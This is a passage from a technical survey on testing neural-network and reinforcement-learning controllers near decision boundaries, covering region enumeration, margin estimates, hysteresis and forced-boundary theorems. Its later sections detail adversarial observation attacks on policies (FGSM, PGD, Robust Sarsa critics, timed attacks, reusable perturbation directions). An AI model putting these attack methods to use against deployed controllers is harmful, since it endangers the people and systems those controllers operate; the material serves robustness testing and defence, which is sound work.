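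They first recorded a run of the fully trained policy and passed that same run through the networks from earlier in training. On HalfCheetah, the number of boundary crossings along this fixed run rose gradually by about 50% over training. They then let each network produce its own run. Early runs were short and had a high density of crossings. As the policy improved, the number of crossings grew, but the length of the runs grew faster, so the density fell. The density along runs of random actions was in the same range as along the final policy's run.

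Training therefore does not concentrate facets strongly on the routes a policy uses, and regions on the route may be about as large as regions off it. The result held with another reinforcement learning algorithm, SAC, from a different starting point, and on LunarLander, a task without a repeating gait. It did not hold for policies that imitated a trained policy, which had far fewer crossings and showed no general increase. These counts include every facet, whether the gain changes a lot there or hardly at all. A tester looking for steep transitions therefore also needs the gain on each piece, which takes little extra work to record during the sweep.

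Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and counted the regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The count was close to the number of units before training, dipped slightly early on, and then recovered. Cohan and colleagues found that the density of regions along lines through the origin also stayed roughly constant while their policies trained. The number of units therefore gives a rough forecast of how many facets a sweep along such a line will meet.

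### Listing every region

A tester can be sure of finding every boundary by listing every linear region. Robinson and colleagues' algorithm, described earlier, does this layer by layer, splitting all existing regions whenever it adds a unit. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, instead start from one region and cross one facet at a time.

The algorithm evaluates the network at a starting point and records which units are on. The region is the set of inputs that satisfy one inequality per unit, but most of these inequalities are redundant because others imply them. To test an inequality a·x ≤ b, the algorithm removes it and solves a linear program that maximises a·x subject to the remaining inequalities. If the maximum is at most b, the inequality is redundant. The inequalities that are not redundant define the region's facets.

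The algorithm then crosses each facet by switching the unit whose z is zero there. In a deep network, this can also change units in later layers, such as a unit that received only zeros and may receive a signal once an earlier unit switches on. Vincent and Schwager prove a rule for which units can change. Every unit whose z is not zero on the facet keeps its state, because z is continuous. The algorithm adds the neighbouring region to its list unless it's already there, and continues until no unexplored facets remain.

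For the flawed controller, the algorithm can start at zero, where all three units are off. The inequalities for this region are x ≤ 3.51, x ≤ 3.525 and x ≤ 3.54, and only x ≤ 3.51 defines a facet. Crossing that facet switches on the first unit and gives the region from 3.51 to 3.525. Two more crossings give the remaining regions. In each region, the gap between the scores is a single affine function, so a simple calculation shows whether a decision boundary passes through that region.

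Vincent and Schwager note that a network with N units and n inputs usually has closer to Nⁿ regions than 2ᴺ, the number of possible on/off patterns. Even Nⁿ is a high estimate, since their network with 40 units and two inputs had 248 regions rather than 1,600. But the estimate grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which limits the method to networks with few inputs. With 100 units and 20 inputs, it is 10⁴⁰.

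They also applied the method to a controller that uses camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline of a runway. Listing regions in the space of images would have been infeasible, so they used a second network that turns the aircraft's position and heading into an approximate image, and a third that predicts the aircraft's motion. Together, the three networks form one ReLU network with two inputs. It had 93,298 regions, and listing them took 44 hours. The result is a complete map of how the control loop behaves with the images that the second network can produce. It does not cover manipulated images, because the manipulation would be a third input.

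A tester doesn't always need a complete list of regions. Vincent and Schwager tested four of the 45 networks of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 units. The networks should never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Two of them broke this rule, and the algorithm found a region with the wrong advice in 0.01 seconds because it could stop at the first one. Three other tools took between 0.7 and 6.7 seconds. For the two networks that obeyed the rule, the algorithm had to check every region in the range, which took 20 and 32 seconds, about twice as long as the fastest of the other tools. A tester can also list only the regions in a box of side 2ε around an observation, which covers everything a max-norm attacker can reach at that step.

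### Estimating the distance for images

For an image, the usual starting point is the margin formula for a single linear region, with the gradient at the image in place of the weights. If h is again the gap between the scores of the chosen action and a rival, the estimated Euclidean distance to their boundary is

d = h(x) / ‖∇h(x)‖,

where ∇h is the difference between the gradients of the two scores. The nearest point of the estimated boundary is p = x − h∇h/‖∇h‖².

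The estimate extends the affine rule at x as far as p, so it is reliable only if p lies in the same linear region as x. The tester can check this by comparing which units are on at the two points. If p lies in a different region, the estimate can be too small or too large. For example, suppose the gap is h = 2 − ReLU(x) + c·ReLU(x − 1). At x = 0.5, h is 1.5 and the slope is −1, so d is 1.5. If c is 1, the gap never falls below 1 and there is no boundary. If c is −4, the gap reaches zero at x = 1.2, which is less than half the estimated distance away.

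Even if p is in the same linear region as x, d is only an upper limit on the margin. At x = 3.4 in the flawed controller, the gap is 6.8 and its slope is 2, so d is 3.4 and p is 0. There is a boundary at 0, in the same linear region, but another lies at 3.52, only 0.12 away in the other direction. The estimate is exact if the nearest facet is at least d away, because no boundary with that rival can then be closer. Here the nearest facet is 0.11 away, so the tester has reason to doubt the estimate.

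In large networks this stricter test will usually fail. Hanin and Rolnick found that in a network of N units, the average distance from an input to the nearest facet stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N during training. For 192 units, that is a Euclidean distance of 0.002 to 0.008. The FGSM perturbation of 0.25 per pixel in the example with threes and sevens has a length of 7. Even allowing for different networks and pixel scales, that is far beyond the region where the formula is exact.

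A tester can improve the estimate by moving to p, recalculating the gradient there and repeating until the action changes. The distance from x to that point is an upper limit on the margin, whatever regions lie in between. A line sweep from x to the point then shows whether the action changes earlier. Finding the exact nearest boundary requires searching outward through neighbouring regions, which is a form of verification and much slower.

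### Reusing one sensitive direction

Repeating the search for every frame of a run takes a lot of computation, but some directions lead to a boundary from many states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* tests this on policies trained with a version of DQN on Atari games. It searches for a very small perturbation that changes the action in one randomly chosen frame. It then keeps only the perturbation's direction and adds a step of fixed length in that direction to every frame of a different run. In a further test, the direction comes from another game.

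The table shows the resulting loss of score, where 0 means no loss and 1 means the score of an agent that always takes the worst action. Each figure is an average over ten runs. The search in these runs favoured perturbations that change few pixels. The random noise has the same length as the perturbations.

| Game | New direction for every frame | One direction from one frame | One direction from another game | Random noise |
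|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| RoadRunner | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

In four of the six games, perturbing every frame in the same direction did more damage than choosing a new direction for each frame. In JamesBond, this was because the new directions pushed the policy towards different actions, while the single direction kept pushing it towards the same action and stopped the agent from jumping far enough over obstacles. Crossing the nearest boundary in each frame therefore does not always do the most damage.

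The directions also transferred to policies trained to resist perturbations. A direction from an ordinary Pong policy made a hardened one lose its whole score, and the corresponding losses were 0.76 in BankHeist and 0.40 in RoadRunner. A tester who has found a sensitive direction on an ordinary policy can therefore try it on a hardened one with little extra computation. The approach is less dependable when the search minimises only the Euclidean length, in which case the loss from another game's direction ranged from 0.02 in TimePilot to 0.97 in Pong.

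Some harmful changes require no search. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, changed the brightness of the frames, blurred them, or rotated and shifted them slightly, without using any information about the policy. Rotating BankHeist's frames by 1.4 degrees reduced the score to 2, while a perturbation computed from the policy reduced it to 15. Korkmaz concludes that sensitive directions are abundant. The changes were small on a measure designed to match human perception, but a rotation can change individual pixels a lot, so these results are weak evidence about the margin in the max norm.

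### Why random tests miss thin bands

Random testing can miss a flaw that an attacker would easily exploit. The flawed controller's band covers about 0.1% of the range from −5 to 5. A tester who checks 1,000 random observations has a 37% chance of missing the band, and needs about 3,000 to reduce that chance to 5%.

Complete runs are a better test because a run that starts outside the band can enter it later. But near 3.5 the state moves by about 0.3 per step, so most runs jump over the 0.01-wide band. If the starting points are spread evenly between −5 and 5, only about 0.6% of runs fail, so a test of 100 runs has a 55% chance of finding no failures.

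An attacker who can shift the observation by up to 0.1 can move it into the faulty band whenever the true state is between 3.42 and 3.63. About 13% of runs pass through that range, so a single false reading raises the failure rate from 0.6% to 13%. The attack widens the range of vulnerable states from 0.01 to 0.21, so a flaw too narrow for ordinary tests to find can still be serious.

Random testing gets harder with more inputs if the flaw is small in every direction. A pocket that spans 1% of the range of each of five inputs fills only one part in 10 billion of the space. A band that is thin in one direction and long in all others can fill 0.1% of the space however many inputs there are, and testing along a line that crosses it will find it. The starting positions from which a controller collides with an obstacle can also form bands like this.

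### Deciding which boundaries matter

A tester with a long list of boundaries should decide which to examine first based mainly on how much the action changes at the boundary, how often runs come within ε of it, and how much time remains to correct a wrong action.

The change in action is easy to calculate. At a decision boundary, it is the difference between the actions on either side. For a continuous controller, it is the largest change that an error of ε can cause nearby. Facets where the gain hardly changes can be ranked last.

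To measure how often runs come near a boundary, the tester can record the smallest distance to it in each run and count the runs where this falls below ε. Counting runs is better than counting steps because one false reading may be enough to change a run's outcome, as it was for the controller that steers around an obstacle. Cohan and colleagues found that HalfCheetah's runs kept returning to the same regions because of its gait, so if a boundary lies along that gait, an attacker has a chance to exploit it at every stride.

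The time left to correct is the number of consecutive wrong actions the system can survive. In the flawed controller, the action changes by 2 both at zero and at the edges of the band. Near zero, three wrong actions of +1 take the state from 0.01 to 1.01, 2.21 and 3.66, all of which are recoverable, and a fourth wrong action takes it past 5. At 3.52, a single wrong action is fatal. The band is therefore the more urgent problem, even though only 13% of runs come within 0.1 of it and many come close to zero every few steps.

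A tester with a simulator can measure how many wrong actions near a boundary it takes to make a run fail. They restart a recorded run at a state near the boundary, force the action from the other side for one step, and let the controller continue. They repeat this with two forced steps, then three, until the run fails. Multiplying the share of runs that come near the boundary by the share of those that fail after a forced error gives a rough estimate of the damage an attacker could do there.

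When no simulator is available, a policy's own estimates of the return of each action can be used instead, with less computation. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, set one pixel of a frame to zero at a time and noted which action the policy then preferred. The measure is the estimated return of the original action minus that of the new one, both taken from the unaltered frame. It is zero if the action doesn't change and large if the new action has a much lower estimated return. In RoadRunner, the pixels to which an ordinary policy was most sensitive were in a part of the screen that the agent can't reach. Because the measure relies on the network's own estimates, it will rank a boundary too low if the policy underestimates the danger of the action next to it.

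## Tasks that force a boundary, and controllers with memory

A designer can remove some of the boundaries that a tester finds. The flawed controller's band near 3.52 serves no purpose, and its boundary at zero is also unnecessary, because the clipped controller recovers the same starts without any decision boundary. A boundary caused by an obstacle is harder to remove, because a good policy passes the obstacle on the left from some states and on the right from others, and the action has to change somewhere in between.

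A small steering example illustrates most of the problem. A vehicle moves forward at speed 1 and sideways at speed u. Every 0.05 time units, the controller observes the sideways position y, which is positive to the left, and sets u between −1 and 1. A wall one unit ahead covers y from −0.3 to 0.3, so the vehicle has 20 steps to clear it. The simplest rule steers away from the centre at full sideways speed, with u = 1 if the observed y is zero or more and u = −1 if it is negative. Starting from y = 0.02, the vehicle moves 0.05 to the left at each step and passes the wall at y = 1.02.

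This rule has a decision boundary at zero. To avoid the jump there, a designer could use the smooth rule u = clip(5y), which limits 5y to the range from −1 to 1. A vehicle that starts at y = 0.02 is then at y = 0.68 when it passes the wall. One that starts at 0.003 steers so gently at first that it only reaches 0.26 and hits the wall. Every start within about 0.0036 of the centre ends in a collision, although all the observations are correct. If the controller updated its action continuously, this band would extend 0.0022 to each side. A steeper rule narrows the band, to about 0.00003 on each side for a gain of 10 with continuous updates. No finite gain removes it, because a vehicle at exactly y = 0 drives straight ahead.

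### When a task forces a boundary

Any continuous rule that uses both sides has this problem. Under such a rule, where the vehicle reaches the wall changes continuously with its starting position. If the vehicle passes to the left of the wall from one start and to the right from another, there must be some start between them from which it hits the middle of the wall.

Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this for plants with continuous dynamics, a set of forbidden states and a goal that every run must reach by a fixed time T. They define the reachable tuple as the set of all pairs (x, t) for which the system can be in state x at time t. They call a set contractible if every loop in it can shrink to a point without touching a forbidden state. A loop around an obstacle cannot shrink this way.

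Their first theorem is that no continuous policy can match the best policy if the best policy's reachable tuple is not contractible. In the steering example, the best run from the left, the best run from the right, the line of starts and the line of finishing positions form a loop around the wall. A safe continuous policy therefore has to give up one of the two routes.

The second theorem is about safety. If the possible starts include a ring around the obstacle and the goal is contractible, no continuous policy brings every start safely to the goal by time T. To prove this, Zou and colleagues run the policy from every point of the ring at once. At any later time the states still form a closed curve, because a continuous policy keeps neighbouring runs together. If the policy brings every start safely to the goal, the curve never touches the obstacle, and at time T it lies inside the goal,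 where it can shrink to a point. The ring could then be shrunk to a point without crossing the obstacle, which is impossible.

The second theorem doesn't apply to the steering example, because the starts lie side by side in front of the wall and do not surround it. The constant rule u = 1 is continuous and safe there. It clears the wall from every start above −0.7, and observation errors can't affect it because it doesn't depend on the observation. But a vehicle starting at −0.5 has to cross in front of the wall to pass on the far side.

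Other conditions besides a ring of starts also rule out such a one-sided policy. From y = −0.8 the vehicle can get no further left than 0.2, so it must pass on the right, and from 0.8 it must pass on the left. If the policy has to handle both of these starts and everything between them, every continuous policy hits the wall from at least one start. A shorter distance to the wall has the same effect. A vehicle at −0.5 can reach the left side from one unit away but not from half a unit away. To test whether a task forces a jump, one can therefore work out which sides the vehicle can still reach from each start. The task forces a jump if one start allows only the left side, another allows only the right, and the policy must also handle the starts between them. Zou and colleagues call collisions under a continuous policy inevitable in their road task. That holds if the starts or the remaining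 distance rule out a policy that always passes on the same side.

### Targets that force a boundary without any wall

Control theorists knew about the obstacle problem long before reinforcement learning researchers took it up. Sontag (1999), in *Stability and Stabilization*, illustrates it with a dog that wants to reach a cat behind a rectangular obstacle. At some position, the dog must make a discontinuous choice between left and right. This follows from a theorem by Milnor that the set of states from which a continuous closed loop settles at a target must be smoothly deformable into ordinary space, which has no holes.

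The same reasoning applies to a point that moves around a circle and has to come to rest at a target. The rule must push the point clockwise just to one side of the target and counterclockwise just to the other. To change direction over the rest of the circle, a continuous rule must be zero somewhere, and a point that starts there never moves. Pushing in the same direction everywhere except at the target doesn't help, because a point that overshoots slightly has to travel the whole circle again.

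Some plants cannot be steered stably to a target by any continuous rule, even when there are no obstacles. Sontag's example is a shopping cart whose back wheels cannot slip sideways. A cart beside its target and parallel to it cannot go there directly, so it has to turn clockwise or counterclockwise first. Brockett's condition identifies many such plants from their equations alone. A continuous rule can steer a plant stably to the target only if states and actions close to their resting values can produce every sufficiently small velocity. The cart fails this condition because it cannot move purely sideways while facing roughly forwards. Sontag also gives an example of a plant that meets the condition but still needs a discontinuous rule.

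### Experiments with policies that can jump

Neural networks with continuous outputs cannot represent a jump, so Zou and colleagues developed multimodal policy optimization (MUPO) to train a policy that can. Their network outputs several candidate actions with a probability for each, and the controller applies the most probable one. They also limit how steeply each candidate can vary with the state, so that jumps come from switching between candidates rather than from a very steep network.

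Zou and colleagues compared MUPO with two standard algorithms for continuous policies, SAC and DSAC, on a simulated car. In one task the car had to go around a stationary obstacle and return to its path. During training, MUPO and DSAC earned similar returns and both appeared safe, since random starts rarely fall in the narrow band from which a continuous policy fails. When the car was placed at +0.01, 0 and −0.01 m from the centre, MUPO's policy switched sides abruptly between these starts, while DSAC's policy changed its steering smoothly and violated the safety constraint.

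In a second task, another vehicle approached from the left, and the car could accelerate to pass first or brake to give way. The continuous policies again interpolated between the two near the point where the choice changes, so the forced boundary was in acceleration rather than steering.

Zou and colleagues also ran a real mobile robot at 0.3 m/s towards a square obstacle in the middle of its path. With a continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started to one side but hit it when it started in the centre. With the jumping policy, it avoided the obstacle from all the starting positions. The experiments they describe vary the starting position, and none adds deliberate errors to the observations.

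### Why small errors defeat a jump

The jumping rule in the steering example is vulnerable to observation errors. Suppose an attacker can shift each observation by up to 0.04. At y = 0.02 the attacker presents −0.02, and the vehicle moves right to −0.03. There the attacker presents 0.01, and the vehicle moves back to 0.02. This continues until the vehicle hits the wall. The vehicle still hits the wall if the attacker stops after 15 of the 20 steps, because it is then at −0.03 and five correct moves take it only to −0.28.

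Random errors of this size almost never cause a collision. If each error is uniformly distributed between −0.04 and 0.04, the chance that 15 in a row all reverse the choice is about one in 137 billion. After one correct move the vehicle is at least 0.07 from the centre, so an error of 0.04 can no longer change the sign.

To hold the vehicle, the attacker has to reverse the sign at both ends of a zigzag 0.05 wide, so the budget must exceed 0.025, half the sideways distance covered in one step. If the controller updates ten times as often, the vehicle moves only 0.005 per step, and the attacker needs just over 0.0025 to hold a vehicle that starts close enough to the centre. Faster updates usually improve control, but they make this attack easier.

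The smooth rule does no better, because wherever |y| is at most ε, the attacker can present an observation of zero. Then u is zero and the vehicle drives straight ahead. A budget of about 0.017 is enough to cause a collision from y = 0.02, because the vehicle then drifts left too slowly to avoid the wall.

Sontag explains that if the rule is continuous, a small observation error changes the action only a little, and a stable loop remains stable. This argument fails where the rule jumps. He considers a state that can move only around a circle, with the target at the bottom and a rule that always descends on the nearer side. Near the top, an observation that places the state on the wrong side makes it climb back towards the top, and a series of such errors can keep it there.

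He also shows that a memoryless rule can withstand small errors, however often it updates, if and only if there is a control-Lyapunov function with a continuous gradient. A control-Lyapunov function measures how far the system is from its target, and some available action can always reduce it. If its gradient is continuous, an action that reduces it at the observed state also reduces it at the true state nearby. If the function has a crease, the direction of progress flips there, and the best action at the observed state can be the wrong one at the true state. The steering example has a crease at y = 0, where moving in either direction reduces the sideways distance still to cover, 0.3 − |y|.

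Sontag concludes that if the action enters a plant linearly and no rule that is continuous away from the target can stabilise the plant, then no memoryless rule with a jump can stabilise it robustly either. So when a task forces the designer to use a jump, the jump is fragile as long as the controller decides from the current observation alone. These theorems concern steering a system to a point in open space, not past a wall, but in the steering example the error needed to cause a collision also shrinks to zero as updates become more frequent.

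There are two ways around this that keep the same rule. One is to restrict which errors are allowed. Ancona and Bressan (2001), in *Flow Stability of Patchy Vector Fields and Robust Feedback Stabilization*, study rules made of overlapping patches, where the motion at the edge of each patch points into that patch. They prove that such a rule tolerates errors with a small total variation, meaning the sum of the changes in the error over the run. Each disturbed run then stays close to some run of the undisturbed system, though not necessarily the one from the same start. A sensor with a constant bias of −0.04 meets this condition after the first reading. In the steering example, this bias sends a vehicle starting at 0.02 to the right, and it passes the wall safely at −0.98. The attacker's errors change by 0.08 at every step, which badly violates the condition. The theorem therefore helps with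 a miscalibrated sensor but doesn't protect against an attacker.

The other way is to keep each choice for a minimum time. Sontag proves that a jumping rule tolerates errors up to a fixed fraction of the shortest time between updates, provided that the longest time between updates isn't too long. If the vehicle in the steering example keeps each choice for 0.2 time units instead of 0.05, every choice moves it 0.2 sideways, and the attacker needs a budget of more than 0.1 to hold it from any start. But the controller cannot react to anything new during that time. Sontag notes that such a controller needs memory to keep track of what it chose and when.

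### Giving the steering controller a memory

Hysteresis is a form of memory that depends on distance rather than time. The controller stores its current side and changes it only when the observation is well past the boundary. In the steering example, a controller set to pass on the left switches to the right only if it observes y below −0.1, and one set to pass on the right switches to the left only if it observes y above 0.1.

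With a budget of 0.04, the attacker can no longer hold the vehicle. If the vehicle starts at 0.02 and is set to pass on the left, the lowest observation the attacker can produce is −0.02, which is far from the threshold, so the vehicle passes at 1.02. If it is set to pass on the right, it passes at −0.98. The attacker may still cause one switch, for example by shifting the observation to −0.12 when the true position is −0.08. To cause a switch back, the attacker would then have to produce an observation above 0.1 while the vehicle is already moving to the right.

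In general, let the thresholds be at −h and h. A switch to the right requires a true position below ε − h, and a switch back requires one above h − ε. If h is at least ε, these ranges lie on opposite sides of zero, so the attacker cannot make the controller alternate. The overlap between the two settings, which is 2h wide, should therefore be at least twice the error budget.

The table compares the rules, and its last two columns give the budget an attacker has to exceed to force a collision. For the rule with memory, the figures hold whichever side the controller is set to at the start. The controllers choose a new action every 0.05 time units unless the table lists a different interval.

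| Rule | Starts that collide without any error | Budget needed from y = 0.02 | Budget needed from the worst start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, clip(5y) | within 0.0036 of the centre | 0.017 | 0 |
| Sign of y | none | 0.03 | 0.025 |
| Sign of y, new action every 0.005 | none | 0.02 | 0.0025 |
| Sign of y with memory, thresholds at ±0.1 | none | 0.13 | 0.125 |

Memory adds h, here 0.1, to the error that the jumping rule can withstand.

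### Learning a policy with hysteresis

In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) developed a method for adding this kind of memory to a learned policy. It centres on the critical set, the states around which the closed loop sends arbitrarily close starting points in opposite directions. In the steering example, this is the line y = 0 in front of the wall.

A critical set is not the same as a decision boundary. The two-action controller for the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u has a decision boundary at zero, but runs from both sides head towards zero, so zero is not critical. The smooth steering rule has no decision boundary, yet y = 0 is critical because runs on either side separate. The clipped controller's limits of recovery, −5 and 5, are also critical, but small observation errors do not change the action there, so memory would not help. A tester can check whether a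 suspected boundary is critical by starting a run on each side and seeing whether the two separate.

The method has seven steps. De Priester and colleagues illustrate them with a point that has to move around a circle of radius 1 to reach the target at angle 0. The policy controls its speed and direction, and the critical point is opposite the target, at angle π.

1. Train a policy on the whole state space with any suitable algorithm. On the circle, PPO learned to turn the point clockwise in the upper half and counterclockwise in the lower half.
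2. Find the critical set of this policy.
3. Divide the state space into two parts that meet only in the critical set, which here are the upper and lower halves of the circle.
4. Give each part its own copy of the policy, so that one copy only turns clockwise and the other only counterclockwise.
5. Extend each part beyond the critical set. To do this, run the closed loop backwards in time from states near the critical set, so that the motion leads towards it and past it, and add the states reached on the far side. With a backward run of 0.5 seconds, the parts grow to the angles from 0 to 1.13π and from 0.87π to 2π.
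6. Train the policy again, separately on each extended part. This costs no more than the original training, according to de Priester and colleagues, because it starts from the policy of step 1 and neither new policy has to learn a jump.
7. Combine the two policies with a memory variable q that is 0 or 1. The controller follows policy q as long as the state stays in that policy's extended part, and changes q when the state leaves it.

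With observation errors of magnitude 0.1, the ordinary PPO policy on the circle reached the target from starts well away from the critical point, but when it started at the critical point, it was still stuck nearby after 4 seconds. The policy with memory reached the target from the critical point under the same errors.

The second example is a vehicle that moves as in the steering example, but with five possible sideways speeds (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1). It has to get past an obstacle to a target three units ahead. A policy trained with DQN steered left from a start at 0.15 and right from −0.15, but hit the obstacle from zero when the observation of y contained errors of 0.1. With a controller that had memory, the vehicle passed the obstacle and reached the target from all five starts tested between −0.15 and 0.15.

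The errors that De Priester and colleagues study are noise, which almost never caused a collision in the steering example. Larger errors and faster updates make noise more dangerous. Suppose the errors are equally likely to take any value between −0.2 and 0.2 and the controller updates very often. At position y, the observation is positive with probability (0.2 + y)/0.4, so the vehicle's average sideways speed is 5y. On average, noise turns the jumping rule into the smooth rule clip(5y), which has a band of starting positions that end in a collision.

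De Priester and colleagues require the overlap to be wider than the magnitude of the noise. They estimated the overlaps from starting points at which the direction depended on q, and found widths of more than 0.2π, or 0.63, on the circle and at least 0.11 for the vehicle. Both exceed the noise magnitude of 0.1. But by the calculation for the steering example, an overlap must be twice the budget, or 0.2, to withstand an attacker. The circle's overlap meets this requirement, but a vehicle overlap of 0.11 does not. With thresholds at ±0.055 and a budget of 0.1, an attacker can make a vehicle at 0.02 appear to be at −0.08 and then, when it reaches −0.03, make it appear to be at 0.07. Each observation triggers a switch, so the vehicle zigzags into the wall as before. Their simulations did not include errors chosen in this way.

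### Why both papers can be right

Zou and colleagues recommend policies that jump, while de Priester and colleagues show that such policies fail under small errors. These findings are compatible. The jump is necessary only because the task needs two different routes, and it is fragile only because a memoryless controller can reverse its choice at any time.

A controller with hysteresis still has a boundary where its decision changes abruptly. If the steering controller is initially set to pass on the left, then with correct observations it passes on the left from starts above −0.1 and on the right from starts below. An attacker can therefore still choose the side when the vehicle starts near −0.1. Memory only prevents the attacker from reversing that choice at the next step. This is enough if both sides are safe, as they are here.

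MUPO's policy has no memory, so its jump is open to the same attack. A designer could add memory by having the policy keep its current candidate action until another action's probability exceeds that of the current one by a set margin. This protects against an attacker only if the margin corresponds to a distance of at least ε in the observation on each side of the boundary, so a fixed margin in probability may be enough in one state and too small in another.

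Deliberate random motion is another way to deal with a forced boundary, besides memory and holding. *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (2026) adds it so that a system cannot remain stuck at a point where its rule gives no direction. This suits a robot that can escape slowly, but the vehicle in the steering example has to be clear of the wall within one time unit.

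### What the method needs to know

Hysteresis-based reinforcement learning has worked in systems with one or two state variables. De Priester and colleagues found the critical sets in their two examples automatically, but finding one in a camera image with thousands of pixels is much harder. If the search misses part of the set, one of the retrained policies may still contain a jump without hysteresis. The original method also divides the state space into only two parts, but *MultiHyRL* extends it to vehicles that have to avoid several obstacles.

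De Priester and colleagues restrict the method to tasks whose rewards are symmetric, so that the two routes around the obstacle are equally good. The critical set is then easy to recognise because it lies on the line of symmetry, but asymmetric tasks can have critical sets too. If the wall in the steering example covered −0.2 to 0.4, the best rule would switch at 0.1 instead of 0, and the argument about continuous rules would still apply.

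The designer also needs a reliable bound on the observation error. Thresholds at ±0.1 are useless against a budget of 0.15, and much wider thresholds require more room to maneuver. With a budget of 0.04, a vehicle at −0.14 may still be set to pass on the left. It then has to travel 0.44 sideways to clear the wall, and it could not avoid a wall closer than that. The controller must therefore settle on a side while the vehicle still has room to reach the far one.

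The evidence for learned policies comes from simulations, while proofs exist for hand-designed controllers. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) uses hysteresis to switch between a rule that avoids the obstacle and one that steers to the target, and proves that the vehicle never enters the obstacle and always reaches its target. In *A Safe Hybrid Control Framework for Car-like Robot with Guaranteed Global Path-Invariance*, Wang, Akhtar and Sanfelice (2025) use hysteresis to switch a simulated car between a rule that brings it close to a path and one that keeps it there.

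Even a proof of robustness may not carry over to the software that runs on the vehicle. Baños, Davó and Cánovas (2017), in *On the robustness of hybrid control systems to measurement noise*, point out that the usual theory allows a controller with memory either to switch or to carry on in some states. Under this theory, the loop is robust if every disturbed run stays close to some permitted run. A program has to choose one of the two options, and a tiny error can then push it onto the permitted run it would not otherwise have taken. The paper gives two examples of systems with such switches, one of them a feedback control system, that satisfy the theory but whose implementations are not robust. At the thresholds of the steering controller this is harmless as long as the vehicle has room to pass on either side, but in another task one of the two permitted runs might be much worse. A tester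 should therefore check the program that will run on the vehicle, with errors that place the observation on both sides of each threshold.

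## Measuring weakness near boundaries by attack

A tester can measure how fragile a controller is by attacking it in simulation. An adversary chooses the observation errors within a stated budget, and the tester records the return or the share of runs that fail. An attack that makes runs fail proves that the controller is at least that weak, but one that causes no failures proves little, because a better attack might succeed. Testers therefore try several attacks with the same budget and report the controller's worst result.

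Random errors of the same size serve as the baseline for an attack, because any further damage must come from the choice of errors. The comparison only works at small budgets, since a tester can't learn much from an attack when noise alone ruins the policy. In their Pong experiments, Kos and Song found that random noise of magnitude 0.02 or less hardly affected the policy, while noise of 0.05 or more severely degraded it. FGSM succeeded at much lower magnitudes.

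The simplest attack, used in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017), draws several random errors at each step and keeps the one that a critic rates worst. A critic is a network that estimates the return that will follow an action. This attack needs no gradient, but when the policy has many inputs, a few random draws will rarely include a harmful direction.

### Repeated gradient steps on the action

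The usual iterated form of FGSM is projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the observation back inside the perturbation budget whenever a step takes it outside. The attacker has to choose what the steps should increase or decrease. The largest change in the action is not always the most harmful, so the obvious choice of maximizing that change can miss more harmful attacks.

*Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) starts from a better objective. The attacker looks for a false observation ŝ that minimises

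Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the return that follows action a in the true state s. An attacker usually doesn't know Q. The paper proves that an optimal policy of a certain kind gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/C), where C is positive and depends only on the state. Taking logarithms turns Q into C·log π(a|s) plus a constant, so the attacker can minimise Σₐ π(a|ŝ) log π(a|s) instead. This shifts probability towards the actions that the policy considers unlikely at the true observation, and it requires only the policy.

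This method can fail because trained policies are not optimal. The flawed controller from earlier wrongly chooses +1 for observations between about 3.52 and 3.53. At a true state of 3.525, its scores rank the fatal action +1 above the safe action −1, so an attacker who trusts this ranking pushes the controller towards −1 and prevents the failure.

### Attacks on the value estimate

A separately trained critic can correct such a ranking. Zhang and colleagues trained one on recorded runs of the policy for their Robust Sarsa attack, which did far more damage on Walker2d than making the largest possible change in the action.

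The attacker follows the critic's slope, so a critic with steep slopes that do not reflect real differences in return would send the search in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a term to the critic's training that penalises large changes in its prediction for small changes in the action. They gradually widen the range of these action changes during training. They also try several weights for the penalty and keep the critic whose attack produces the lowest return. A tester who tries only one weight may overestimate the policy's robustness.

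### Attacks timed by the policy's preferences

An attacker who strikes at every step is easier to detect, and many strikes achieve nothing. In Pong, for example, a wrong move hardly matters while the ball is far from the paddle. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, set out to minimise the return while attacking only a limited number of steps. A run of L steps allows 2ᴸ choices of when to attack, so they used a simple rule. For each state they computed

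c(s) = maxₐ π(a|s) − minₐ π(a|s),

the gap between the probabilities of the most and least preferred actions, and attacked only where c(s) was at least a threshold β. For DQN policies, they first converted the estimated returns into probabilities. At each chosen step they searched for a perturbation, with a max-norm size of about 0.007, that made the policy take its least preferred action.

Lin and colleagues found that, in five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the steps did as much damage on average as attacking all of them. They did not compare this with random noise, or with attacks on a randomly chosen quarter of the steps, so it is unclear how much their rule for choosing steps contributed to the result. Kos and Song, who timed their attacks using the policy's estimate of future return, also found this more efficient than perturbing every frame.

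With two actions, c(s) is zero at the decision boundary and grows with distance from it. The rule therefore avoids attacking near the boundary, which can be a serious mistake. In the steering example, an attacker with a budget of 0.04 can hold the vehicle in front of the wall by reversing its choice at every step. If the scores for left and right are y and −y, where y is the sideways position, then c is the hyperbolic tangent of |y|. While the attacker holds the vehicle, c never exceeds 0.03, so a timed attack with a threshold of 0.1 never begins and the vehicle passes safely.

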